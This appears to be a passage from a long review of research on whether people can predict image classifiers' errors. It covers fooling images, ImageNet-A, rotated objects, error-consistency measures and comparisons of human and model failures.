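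People may find it easier to guess the wrong label when an image fools many networks, since an error that different networks share could come from something more obvious in the picture. Zhou and Firestone similarly conjectured that an attack will tend to produce images that look to people like the wrong answer if it is visible to the eye, works on many networks and fools a system that is otherwise as accurate as people. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People's agreement with the networks was again well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but below chance when the alternatives were plausible ones based on labels that other people had suggested for the images. This suggests that the images look somewhat like the wrong answer, but that other answers fit them at least as well.

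For some images, people guess the machine's label at or near chance. Dujmović and colleagues made static pictures by starting from random pixels and adjusting them until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a chosen label with over 99% confidence. When people had to pick the right picture out of three, their agreement with the network was at chance overall and not significantly higher for any single picture. Agreement was also close to the chance level of 10% for images made to fool a network that classifies handwritten digits, at 10.4% for one type and 13.5% for another.

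Firestone calls the result on static pictures the paper's most interesting contribution, but suspects that the limits of human eyesight explain it, because a network receives exact pixel values while a person views a screen through imperfect eyes. Zhou and Firestone had already doubted that people could see a gibbon in a well-known photograph of a panda that researchers had altered by slightly changing every pixel. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation in general, since networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, and anyone can see those changes. This reply is especially relevant to unusual poses, where the person sees everything the network receives but draws a different conclusion.

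### What survives of the claim

In the published review, Firestone describes the aim of the original paper as modest. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who made the fooling images, had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and Zhou and Firestone wanted to show that this was wrong. According to Firestone, Nguyen later agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement. Any agreement reliably above chance is enough to refute the phrase, and all eight experiments found such agreement on either measure. Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that such images were possible, and had noted that some were recognisable to a person who knew the label. They also quote stronger language from Zhou and Firestone's paper, such as "surprisingly universal agreement".

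People notice some of the surface features that lead a network to its wrong label, such as a colour, a curve or a repeated pattern. This lets them rule out many other labels, but they usually can't name the one the network gives, so their guesses aren't a reliable guide to its errors.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defends the method more generally. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer that a picture looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. People normally can, so an experimenter who wants a fair comparison should restrict them in the same way. This is a good reason to use forced choice when asking whether people and networks see similar things. But the network had 1,000 labels and people had at most 48, so most of the labels that might have tempted people away from the machine's answer were missing.

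*Can You Hear Me Now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2022) shows that people can know more about distorted speech than they can report. It tested voice commands that a speech-recognition program understands but that listeners in an earlier study could not write down. In forced-choice tests, listeners could sometimes tell the commands from similar noise that contained no speech, and could even solve simple sums spoken with the same kind of distortion. People may likewise know something about a classifier's answer that they would never produce unprompted. That supports the view that people and machines respond to some of the same features, but people who need to see the classifier's answer in a list to pick it can't yet predict it on their own.

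*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that people's own labels are also a poor guide to the labels given by four classifiers trained on adversarial images to make them harder to fool. When the researchers optimised new images against one of these classifiers, its labels matched people's choices only about as often as expected by chance, although people largely agreed with one another. For classifiers that the images did not target, average agreement with a participant was 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between two participants.

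All of these experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of labels. It would probably be even harder for a person to guess exactly which wrong answer a chat model would give.

### Painted objects and turned objects

The experiment with 3D objects comes closest to the problem of unusual poses. Like Alcorn and colleagues' work with a fire engine, it used computer models of objects and the network Inception-v3. It included 106 combinations of a texture with one of ten familiar objects. The network had misclassified each combination with a score above 0.95 from at least three viewpoints. Each participant saw three views each of 53 combinations and, for each combination, chose between the network's label and a random one. Five photographs illustrated each label.

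The average agreement of 59.55% is about what someone would score if they knew the answer for 19 objects out of 100 and guessed at random on the other 81. Zhou and Firestone reported that 83% of participants were above chance, but the reanalysis found only 16.3% significantly above it. Both figures can be right, because the reanalysis used a 99% confidence interval for this experiment, so a participant needed about 37 correct answers out of 53 to pass. If everyone had a 60% chance of being right on each object, about 92% would get more than half right, but only about 8% would reach 37. The reported figures therefore fit a group in which most people knew a little and a few knew more.

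The labels for some of the objects were also easy to guess. The reanalysis shows a dog that the network had labelled "Airedale", a breed of dog. Another dog, labelled "Indian cobra", had a clearly visible added texture.

Rotating a fire engine doesn't add texture or change its paintwork, so any clue to the wrong label "school bus" has to come from the outline and the visible parts. The wrong labels are also less consistent. In tests by Alcorn and colleagues, AlexNet and ResNet-50 usually gave different ones from Inception-v3. If networks trained on the same photographs give different wrong labels, the picture alone doesn't determine the label, and a person has little chance of working it out by looking.

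On the other hand, people might do quite well on turned vehicles if they had to choose between the machine's label and a random one. For something that looks like a fire engine, "school bus" is an obvious choice over "bagel", but choosing between "school bus" and "fireboat" would be much harder. Neither Zhou and Firestone nor Dujmović and colleagues tested people on ordinary objects in unusual poses, so 60% only roughly indicates how well they would do.

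### Guessing an error and foreseeing one

Participants in the "think like a machine" task knew from the start that the machine had given a surprising answer to every picture. In the digit experiment, the correct digit wasn't among the options. As the reanalysis points out, this makes the task different from foreseeing errors. People who know there is an error can look for what might have caused it, but someone trying to foresee errors doesn't know whether the machine will be wrong.

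With fooling images, trying to think like a machine seems to make no difference. The people whom Zhou and Firestone asked only "What is this?" matched the machine on 9.96% of the pictures, against 10.12% for those trying to think like a machine. But a fooling image doesn't show a real object, so a person's own best label is also a reasonable guess at the machine's. When the picture shows a real object, such as a fire engine on its side, most people would label it correctly, and so wrongly predict the answer of a network that labels it "school bus". To predict that answer, they would need some reason to think the network would fail on this picture, and would then have to ignore what they can see.

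People miss some of the errors at each of these steps. Suppose a network misclassifies 30 pictures out of 100, and a person correctly picks out 20 of the 30. If they then name the network's wrong label as often as people did in the 48-label task, they will predict both the picture and the label for only two of the 30 errors. They could still usefully warn about the other 18 without knowing the label, if people can pick out the pictures that a network will get wrong. Nartker and colleagues later tested directly whether people can do this.

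## Whether people can tell which images a machine will get wrong

People can often pick out the photographs that classifiers get wrong, at least when they compare striking failures with easy photographs. They do much worse when the pictures don't divide so clearly into those two groups. They also seem to expect classifiers to handle altered pictures about as well as people do, but the classifiers in the relevant study did worse.

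*When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023) reports the results most favourable to the view that people can predict a classifier's errors. Its five experiments used natural adversarial examples, which are unmodified photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. For example, a classifier may label a bird "sundial" because of its shadow, or a straw beach umbrella "broom". The way researchers find such photographs partly determines how much can be learned from them about people's foresight.

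### How researchers built ImageNet-A

The best-known collection of natural adversarial examples is ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019). The researchers chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that mistakes would be glaring, such as labelling a Persian cat "candle" rather than confusing two similar breeds of terrier. They downloaded photographs tagged with these categories from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They removed a photograph if the networks labelled any of ten crops of it correctly, or if either network gave the right label a score above 0.15. They kept at most 15 photographs for each confusion, then picked clear ones by hand.

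Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 were left after filtering with the networks, and 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions. The researchers picked 80 of these, about one in 1,000 of the original set, but could have found hundreds more with more time.

The finished collection has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, got about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal photographs of the same categories. The researchers estimate that the graduate students who worked on the collection could label about 90% of it correctly.

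A person could spot the causes of some errors. For example, networks had learned to associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Other errors look arbitrary. Classifiers labelled pictures of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", and the label changed erratically from one video frame to the next. Someone might guess that classifiers would have trouble with an alligator in the water, but would be unlikely to predict these labels.

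Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately filtered out photographs of middling difficulty to make a hard test for networks. If an experimenter tests people on the remaining photographs alongside easy ones, the difference in difficulty is unusually large, so people may predict a classifier's failures better than they would on the pictures it processes in ordinary use.

A photograph is a natural adversarial example only for particular classifiers. The photographs in ImageNet-A fooled networks from 2019, but a newer model may label many of them correctly. A person who recognises that kind of photograph therefore knows something about older networks that may not be true of newer ones.

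### Choosing between two options, and watching a stream

In the first experiment by Nartker and colleagues, people without special training predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. They chose between two options each time, so chance was 50%. The researchers describe the predictions as accurate.

One simple explanation for this result is that people pick whichever photograph looks less typical of its category. In the next three experiments, people therefore predicted how the machine would misclassify the photographs, again by choosing between two options. They could anticipate this as well. Someone who only finds a picture of a bird unusual has no reason to choose "sundial", so people must have used something more specific, such as the shape of the shadow. However, as in Zhou and Firestone's label-guessing experiments, a choice between two options is easy when the other option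 is implausible. Even if people could only spot untypical photographs, that would be useful enough for warning an operator.

In the fifth experiment, photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to how someone would supervise a classifier. People had to judge each photograph on its own and decide whether to flag it, instead of only choosing which of two was more likely to cause an error. They could still anticipate misclassifications, and Nartker and colleagues suggest that this skill could be valuable to teams of humans and machines.

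### Trivial and impossible photographs

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found a similar ability with ImageNet's own photographs, and their data also show how much the choice of pictures matters. They compared 13 networks, mostly versions of ResNet-18 that differed in things such as starting weights or the order of training pictures. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the 50,000 validation photographs, and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. The networks averaged 69% accuracy. If every photograph had been equally hard and the networks had erred independently, all 13 would have been right on only about 0.8% of the photographs (0.69<sup>13</sup>), and there would almost certainly have been no photograph that all 13 got wrong.

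The pattern held for 11 very different models, including a vision transformer and CLIP. Of the photographs, 46.0% were "trivial", meaning that at least 10 of the models got them right, 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that at least 10 got them wrong, and 42.5% were in between. Errors in ImageNet's labels explained only a small part of this pattern.

Nine people then saw 149 pairs of photographs and judged which photograph in each pair was easier for a network. Each pair had one that all the networks got right and one that they all got wrong. People chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, while guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%, and even the lowest is far too high to be luck over 149 pairs. The group was small, however, and only two of its members were entirely new to this kind of network. Four others knew about such networks but not the purpose of the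 experiment.

People also tended to be wrong about the same pairs. The average *error consistency* between two people was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than their accuracies alone would produce and 1 means complete overlap. If two people each score 81.4% and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on about 70% of pairs. With an error consistency of 0.59, that rises to about 88%. A majority vote among several people would therefore improve accuracy less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

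In a follow-up, eight people rated 100 trivial, 100 impossible and 100 in-between photographs. Networks were right on 64% of photographs in which people saw one clear main category and 37% of those in which they saw none. Networks were also right on 61% of photographs that people called normal, 55% of those they called slightly odd and 34% of those they called very odd. "Odd" covered orientation, location, size and viewpoint, so unusual poses counted as odd but were not rated separately.

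How odd a photograph looks to people therefore only weakly predicts whether networks will get it wrong. Even in this sample, where a third of the photographs were impossible, networks got about one in three of the very odd ones right and about two in five of the normal ones wrong. People also didn't agree closely on which photographs were odd, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

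The number of different kinds of object in a photograph also mattered. As in ObjectNet's cluttered photographs, a network may name an object that is there but isn't the labelled one. People can easily foresee this error by counting the objects, but that is little evidence of whether they could foresee a network calling a fire engine a school bus.

### How much the selection helps

A standard model of perceptual judgements allows a rough estimate of how people would do on less extreme pictures. It assumes that each picture gives the viewer an impression of difficulty, which varies in a bell curve for trivial pictures and in another, equally wide, for impossible ones. If *d* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, then

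accuracy on pairs = Φ(*d*/√2)

accuracy on single pictures = Φ(*d*/2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The second formula applies when half the pictures are impossible and the viewer uses the best cut-off. The 81.4% that Meding and colleagues measured gives a *d* of 1.26, which would mean about 74% on single pictures. People would lose about 7 percentage points just because they had nothing to compare each picture with.

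Leaving out the in-between pictures probably matters more. Suppose that these lie halfway between the other two kinds in people's impressions, and that people can't tell which of them a particular network will get wrong. Suppose also that the network gets 60% of them right. If an experimenter pairs a random photograph that the network gets right with a random one that it gets wrong, the pairs will be as follows:

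| Network right on | Network wrong on | Share of pairs | People's expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Impossible | 26% | 81% |
| Trivial | In-between | 38% | 67% |
| In-between | Impossible | 14% | 67% |
| In-between | In-between | 21% | 50% |

The average is about 67%. This figure is rough because it rests on invented assumptions, but it suggests that sorting the photographs could account for nearly half of people's advantage over chance.

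Some evidence supports the 50% in the last row. When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible photographs, the error consistency between different networks fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. If two equally accurate networks fail on unrelated sets of photographs, people cannot tell by looking at a photograph which of the two will fail on it. However, removing every photograph on which the networks agree necessarily lowers their measured agreement somewhat, so people may be able to predict failures on the remaining photographs better than these figures suggest.

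### Doing worse than always trusting the machine

People did much worse in an experiment where most of the classifier's answers were right and the errors were not chosen for being extreme. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won’t You See My Neighbor?*, used a classifier that decided whether a picture was related to baseball. Most of the unrelated pictures showed other sports. People saw three rounds of 20 pictures, predicted the classifier's answer to each, and then learned what it was. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in each round.

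The people who saw only the pictures correctly predicted 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 of the classifier's answers in the three rounds. They would have scored 14 by always predicting that the classifier would be right. They recognised about 98% of the pictures themselves, so giving their own answer every time would have got them close to 14. They lost points by predicting errors that didn't happen.

Compared with always trusting the classifier, predicting an error adds one point if the classifier is wrong and subtracts one if it is right. Predicting errors therefore raises someone's score only if more than half of those predictions are correct. Someone who predicted errors on five random pictures per round would, on average, be right on 1.5 of them, wrong on 3.5, and score 12.0, which is what people scored in the first round.

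Someone can score below 14, the score from always predicting success, and still have some knowledge of which pictures the machine will get wrong. Suppose they predict five errors and two of them happen. Their score is 13, but 40% of the pictures they picked were errors, compared with 30% of all the pictures. The people tested by Chandrasekaran and colleagues similarly had some knowledge, but scored slightly lower than they would have by always predicting success.

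People may also have noticed something about the pictures that the classifier wrongly labelled as baseball. They could write comments explaining their predictions, and they commented most often on these pictures, even though they didn't yet know the classifier's answer. They may have seen what was misleading in the pictures but still failed to predict the classifier's answer.

This test was hard because the researchers chose many pictures whose closest matches, by the classifier's measure of similarity, belonged to the other category. A soccer picture that is similar to baseball pictures by this measure may not look like them to a person. Glasgow and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how well people can predict errors on a more typical set of pictures, while the contrast between trivial and impossible photographs probably overstates it.

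### Tools that people still recognise

In *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) applied 17 visual transforms to pictures of tools in ten categories and tested people and six popular classifiers on the results. None of the transforms impaired people's recognition much, and in the few mistakes people made, they mostly confused tools with similar functions. Almost every transform made nearly every classifier less accurate, often severely.

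People's expectations of how the classifiers would perform were closer to the pattern of human errors than to the classifiers' actual performance. Training the models on examples of the transformed pictures improved their accuracy, but they still made errors, so someone who knew that a classifier had received this training couldn't assume it would be right.

*Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020), an earlier article by one of the researchers, covers more kinds of change. According to Mueller, people generally still recognise an object in a line drawing, after a rotation or against an unfamiliar background, while all of these changes affect classifiers. People's recognition depends heavily on an object's three-dimensional shape, which these changes leave intact. Blurring can also severely impair a classifier, while a person can still tell that a blurred figure is human, even without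 being able to make out its age. Mueller calls belief projection, or expecting a machine to think as people do, "cognitive anthropomorphism". *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports the same tendency.

The results with tools could mean that people expect too few errors, that they can't tell which transforms are worst, or both. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of plain pictures right and 20% of blurred ones, and someone expects 95% and 90%. That person is far too optimistic about blurred pictures but still knows they are harder. They would get a perfect score in a task like the one Meding and colleagues used, where people only say which of two pictures is easier. But an operator with the same expectations would rely on the classifier for blurred pictures when they shouldn't.

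### Why people foresee some failures and miss others

People may judge how hard a picture is for a machine by how hard it looks to them, which would explain both the favourable and the unfavourable results. A photograph with five objects and no obvious subject looks difficult, and so does a bird with a prominent shadow, so people expect the machine to get such pictures wrong, and it often does. But they don't expect errors from a change that leaves the object as easy for them to recognise as before, even if it greatly reduces the classifier's accuracy. If so, people predict failures well only when the pictures that look hard to them are also hard for the machine.

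Nartker and colleagues explain their own results similarly, suggesting that people without special training can sense how difficult a photograph is to classify. This sense may be a moment's hesitation, or noticing that something in the picture resembles something else. It can't simply be a failure to recognise the object, since people can correctly label about nine in ten ImageNet-A photographs.

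It is unclear whether people would expect a classifier to fail on objects in unusual poses. A fire engine lying on its side looks odd, but people still recognise it at once. They should predict failure if they judge by how odd the picture looks, and success if they judge by how easily they recognise the object. None of these experiments shows which way people judge.

The results might also differ because of the studies' methods rather than oddness. Meding and colleagues used extreme pictures and asked only for comparisons, while Mueller and colleagues looked at expectations of performance across a range of transforms. Either difference could have led people to succeed in one study and fail in the other, even if they used the same kind of judgement in both.

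An experiment could test this by separating how odd a picture looks from whether a network fails on it. One group of people would rate a large set of pictures for oddness and name the objects in them as fast as possible. The researchers would then pick equal numbers of odd and normal-looking pictures, making sure that the network got half of each kind wrong. A second group would predict the network's errors. Anyone who relied on oddness alone would score 50%. A score well above that would show that people know something more about the network.

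The experiment should include untouched photographs and transformed pictures. The second group should judge some pictures in pairs and others singly, giving each single picture a percentage for how likely the network is to be right. If they did well on pairs but gave percentages that were far too high, the kind of question would explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Abbas and Deny's published pictures of rotated objects would be useful because they show the same objects at many angles. Researchers could check whether people's predictions get worse at the angles where the network's accuracy falls, or only at those where people become slower.

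### Current vision-language models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have asked people to predict which individual images a vision-language model from 2025 or 2026 will get wrong. The studies in which people predicted errors well used classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, and some of those errors may have depended on that restriction. A model that answers in words can describe both a bird and its shadow, so it may make no error on a photograph that an older network got wrong because it had to choose one label.

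Earlier tests of newer models suggest which failures people might predict and which they might not. GPT-5 missed a large train in an office. People might well expect a machine to have trouble with such a strange scene, though they might also think a train is too obvious to miss. GPT-5 also often misjudged which way a photograph had been turned on its side, which people almost never did. Most people probably would not predict this failure, because someone who sees the direction immediately has little reason to suspect that the model can't.

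## Whether people and machines fail on the same images

The more people and machines struggle with the same images, the better people can predict a machine's failures from their own sense of difficulty. To measure this overlap, researchers test people and machines on the same images and compare which ones each gets wrong.

### Error consistency

A person and a network can each be right on 80 pictures out of 100 and fail on completely different ones. Counting the pictures on which they agree is also misleading, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of pictures even if they never fail on the same one. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore introduced error consistency, the measure of shared errors that Meding and colleagues also used. Its formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare people's answers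 to a questionnaire.

Call the two accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. If the errors are unrelated, the observers will be both right or both wrong on this share of the pictures:

*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

If *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share on which they actually are both right or both wrong, error consistency is

*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

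As before, 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance, and 1 means complete overlap. A negative value means the observers share fewer errors than expected by chance.

Suppose a person is right on 90% of pictures and a network on 70%. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 of the pictures. If they actually agree on 70 pictures out of 100, *κ* is (0.70 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.12. The person then fails on 10 pictures and the network on 30, and they share five of these failures, compared with three expected by chance. If the person predicted that the network would fail only on the pictures they got wrong themselves, five of those ten predictions would be correct, and they would miss 25 of the network's 30 failures.

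These accuracies also limit *κ*. The observers must disagree on at least 20 pictures, so their agreement can't exceed 0.80 and *κ* can't exceed 0.14/0.34, or about 0.41. At that limit, the network fails on all ten pictures that the person gets wrong and on 20 others.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that *κ* can be high only if the two observers' accuracies are similar, and that it is always 0 if exactly one of them makes no mistakes. When the accuracies are equal, *κ* would be 0.3, for example, if one observer copied the other's successes and failures on 30% of the pictures and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

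### Turned objects and short glances

Ollikka and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and machines on unusual poses. They chose 51 ImageNet categories, such as airliner, backpack and cannon, and found a 3D model for each. They left out objects that look the same from every side, such as balls, and objects with no clear upright position, such as pens. They rendered each object in 180 random orientations and gave the pictures to EfficientNet, the Noisy Student network that had performed best in Abbas and Deny's tests.

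For each object, the researchers kept an upright picture, a turned one that EfficientNet got right and a turned one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six of the objects, so the final set had 147 pictures, 96 of them showing turned objects. The wrong option in each question was EfficientNet's own answer if it had made a mistake, and otherwise usually its second choice.

Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another 12 for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured squares followed, to interrupt any further visual processing. Everyone then judged the same pictures again with no time limit, taking about two seconds over each. These are the percentages of correct answers, with chance at 50%:

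| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Pure vision networks (average of five) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

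The vision-language models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models, and newer rotation tests mostly require models to judge angles instead of naming objects. Claude 3 Opus got 44 of 96 pictures right (45.8%), which is slightly below chance, but guessing could easily produce that score. Gemini may have succeeded because it trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or on these very objects, since the 3D models were online. Ollikka and colleagues also suggest that a model given the two labels along with the picture can check each label against the picture, as a person can.

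With no time limit, people found almost none of the turned objects hard, so they couldn't use their own difficulty to predict where the networks would fail. With accuracies of 98.9% for people and 67.1% for the networks, *κ* can't exceed about 0.04, even if the networks also failed on every image that people got wrong.

At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the pure vision networks, so high error consistency (*κ*) was possible, but their errors fell on different pictures. The five networks were right on 80.0% of the turned pictures that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2% of those it had got wrong. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, with or without a time limit. Most vision-language models did worse on the pictures that EfficientNet had got wrong, by 32 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18 for GPT-4o, but by less than 5 for the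 two Gemini models. Error consistency was also significantly higher between two networks than between a network and people.

Ollikka and colleagues warn that their selection may be unfair to networks, since they chose nearly half of the turned pictures because EfficientNet got them wrong. They therefore also compared people and networks on just the turned pictures that EfficientNet had got right. People with no time limit were almost always right on these, while SWAG, the best of the five networks, scored 82%. The researchers add that EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses, so finding such failures took no elaborate search. They also caution that the objects were computer models with no background, which isolates the effect of turning but isn't realistic.

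The way the images were chosen weakens the finding about shared errors more than the finding about accuracy. Half were images that one network classified correctly and half were images it got wrong, and the incorrect answer options came from that network's own mistakes. This favours agreement among similar networks, and a random sample of poses would probably show less agreement.

Guessing also lowers *κ* for people. They would score 70% if they knew the answer for 40% of the turned pictures and guessed on the rest. Two people who had to guess on exactly the same pictures would then have an error consistency of only 0.29, because their lucky guesses would often fall on different pictures. Each comparison also used only 96 pictures, while Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. The direction of the result is believable, because people did about equally well on the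 two groups of pictures and networks did not, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Some examples suggest why the errors differ. The networks labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people saw from the overall structure that it couldn't be one. People who saw a jellyfish only briefly tended to call it a "lampshade", which is similar in shape and colour, while the networks got it right, perhaps from the pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on structure and networks more on detail. They acknowledge that a proper test would have to vary an object's surface separately from its shape.

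People who saw pictures for 40 milliseconds failed about as often as the networks did, but not on the same pictures. Their failures often involved a long object pointing towards the viewer, such as a violin or a corkscrew, or a hidden identifying part, such as the face of a watch. The results for the two groups of pictures suggest that people's failures at a glance would be a poor warning of where a network will fail.

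### Distorted photographs

Most other comparisons use photographs that researchers have blurred, covered in noise or otherwise distorted. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and convolutional networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, had an error consistency of 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50.

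Networks may share so many errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested this idea on line drawings. ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same photographs, but only 0.10 with a second ResNet-50, which was trained on photographs repainted in the style of various artworks. On silhouettes, however, the two figures were 0.71 and 0.67, so the training photographs do not fully explain the shared errors.

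The same researchers collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of distorted pictures. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. Xu and colleagues later used 14 kinds of distortion from this collection to compare people with 31 models. A blur setting and a noise setting have no common unit, so they graded each condition by its effect on people. They converted every accuracy *a* to ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100%, and calculated

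Δ = (average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

The logarithm averaged 2.14 for undistorted pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced everyone's accuracy to 50%, where the logarithm is 0, would score −2.14/0.28, or about −7.6. Xu and colleagues excluded the extreme group of conditions from the comparison with models because people were only guessing in those conditions.

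They measured error consistency and also *misclassification agreement*, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong label for pictures they both get wrong, again corrected for chance. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. If a model scores 0.2 with people and two people score 0.4 with each other, the ratio is 0.5. The human–human score serves as a ceiling because people don't all fail on the same pictures, so a model can't be expected to match all of them.

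Error consistency was higher between two people than between people and nearly every model, so one person's failure on an image was better evidence that another person would fail on it than that a model would. People mostly failed on the same images under mild distortions, but their failures became more individual as the distortions grew severe. No model came close to the human level of misclassification agreement overall, but several did under mild distortions, which suggests that some misleading features lead people and machines to the same wrong label.

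In the paper's results, convolutional networks ranked significantly higher than vision transformers for failing like people under mild distortions, and transformers ranked significantly higher under severe ones. Vision-language models such as CLIP ranked high under both kinds of distortion. The abstract matches these results, but the introduction has transformers failing more like people under mild distortions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because the transformer group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network that had more training data than most of the others.

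Transformers were usually the more accurate of the two families on undistorted and barely distorted pictures, so people don't necessarily share the failures of a more accurate model. When the experimenters rotated whole photographs by 90° or 270°, people's accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy on undistorted ones. Someone judging by how hard the pictures were for them would have had little reason to expect a network to fail on the rotated ones.

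### Difficulty that carries over in one direction

Pictures that are hard for people are often hard for machines, but the reverse is much less often true. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the labels that paid online workers and 13 classifiers gave to pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck". The workers were right about 82% of the time, and the classifiers were right 84.5% to 90.0% of the time.

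Both people and classifiers did worse on pictures that people took longer over or disagreed about more. The researchers also sorted the pictures by how many of the other classifiers had been right. A classifier's accuracy rose with this measure at a slope of 1.00, but people's accuracy rose at a slope of only 0.08. Sorting by the classifier's own confidence gave a similar result, with a slope of 0.11 for people.

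If this pattern is general, people's own difficulty with a picture is a somewhat useful warning that a classifier will fail, but it misses many failures on pictures that look easy, such as Mueller and colleagues' pictures of transformed tools. The slopes may exaggerate the asymmetry, because some of the workers' errors were probably careless slips. These can happen on any picture, so they would make people's accuracy look less dependent on difficulty than it is.

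### Whether larger models fail more like people

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues argued in 2021 that larger training sets were narrowing the gap between human and machine errors. They compared 52 models trained on between 1 million and almost 1 billion pictures. Averaged over 17 sets of distorted pictures, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's roughly 1 million photographs, had an error consistency with people of 0.21. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the highest score, 0.28. But the Noisy Student network, trained on 300 million pictures, scored 0.17, about the same as AlexNet from 2012, even though it was the most accurate model on the distorted pictures.

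On five of the 17 sets in the average (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with swapped textures), the errors of more accurate models were more like people's, but not on the other 12, which include rotated photographs.

Part of this split may come from the formula. People were more accurate than the models on the five sets, while the best models were more accurate than people on the other 12. If a person is right 75% of the time and a network 55%, *κ* can't exceed 0.58. The limit rises to 1 when the network also reaches 75%, then falls to 0.27 at 95%. Larger models can therefore appear to become more like people until they match human accuracy and less like people afterwards, even if nothing else about their errors changes. Klein and colleagues recommend testing people on pictures that they get right about half the time, which removes the effect.

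They also recalculated the 2021 scores with margins of error. People still agreed with one another more than with any model, but no model's score differed clearly from those of its neighbours in the ranking. Small gains in error consistency from one model to the next are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) makes a stronger case for convergence. As models and their training sets grew, accuracy and agreement with primate behaviour rose together across model families, but similarity to brain activity did not keep improving. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) reports a similar divergence between accuracy and similarity to brain activity. However, if behaviour becomes more human-like only as accuracy rises, this may be more because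 models and people make similar numbers of errors than because they tend to fail on the same images.

The best recent evidence comes from a study of silhouettes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects and compared their errors with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. Of the models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Four of these also had error consistency with people at least as high as that between two people, and Claude-Opus-4.6 had the highest. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of the human level, although several were as accurate as those four.

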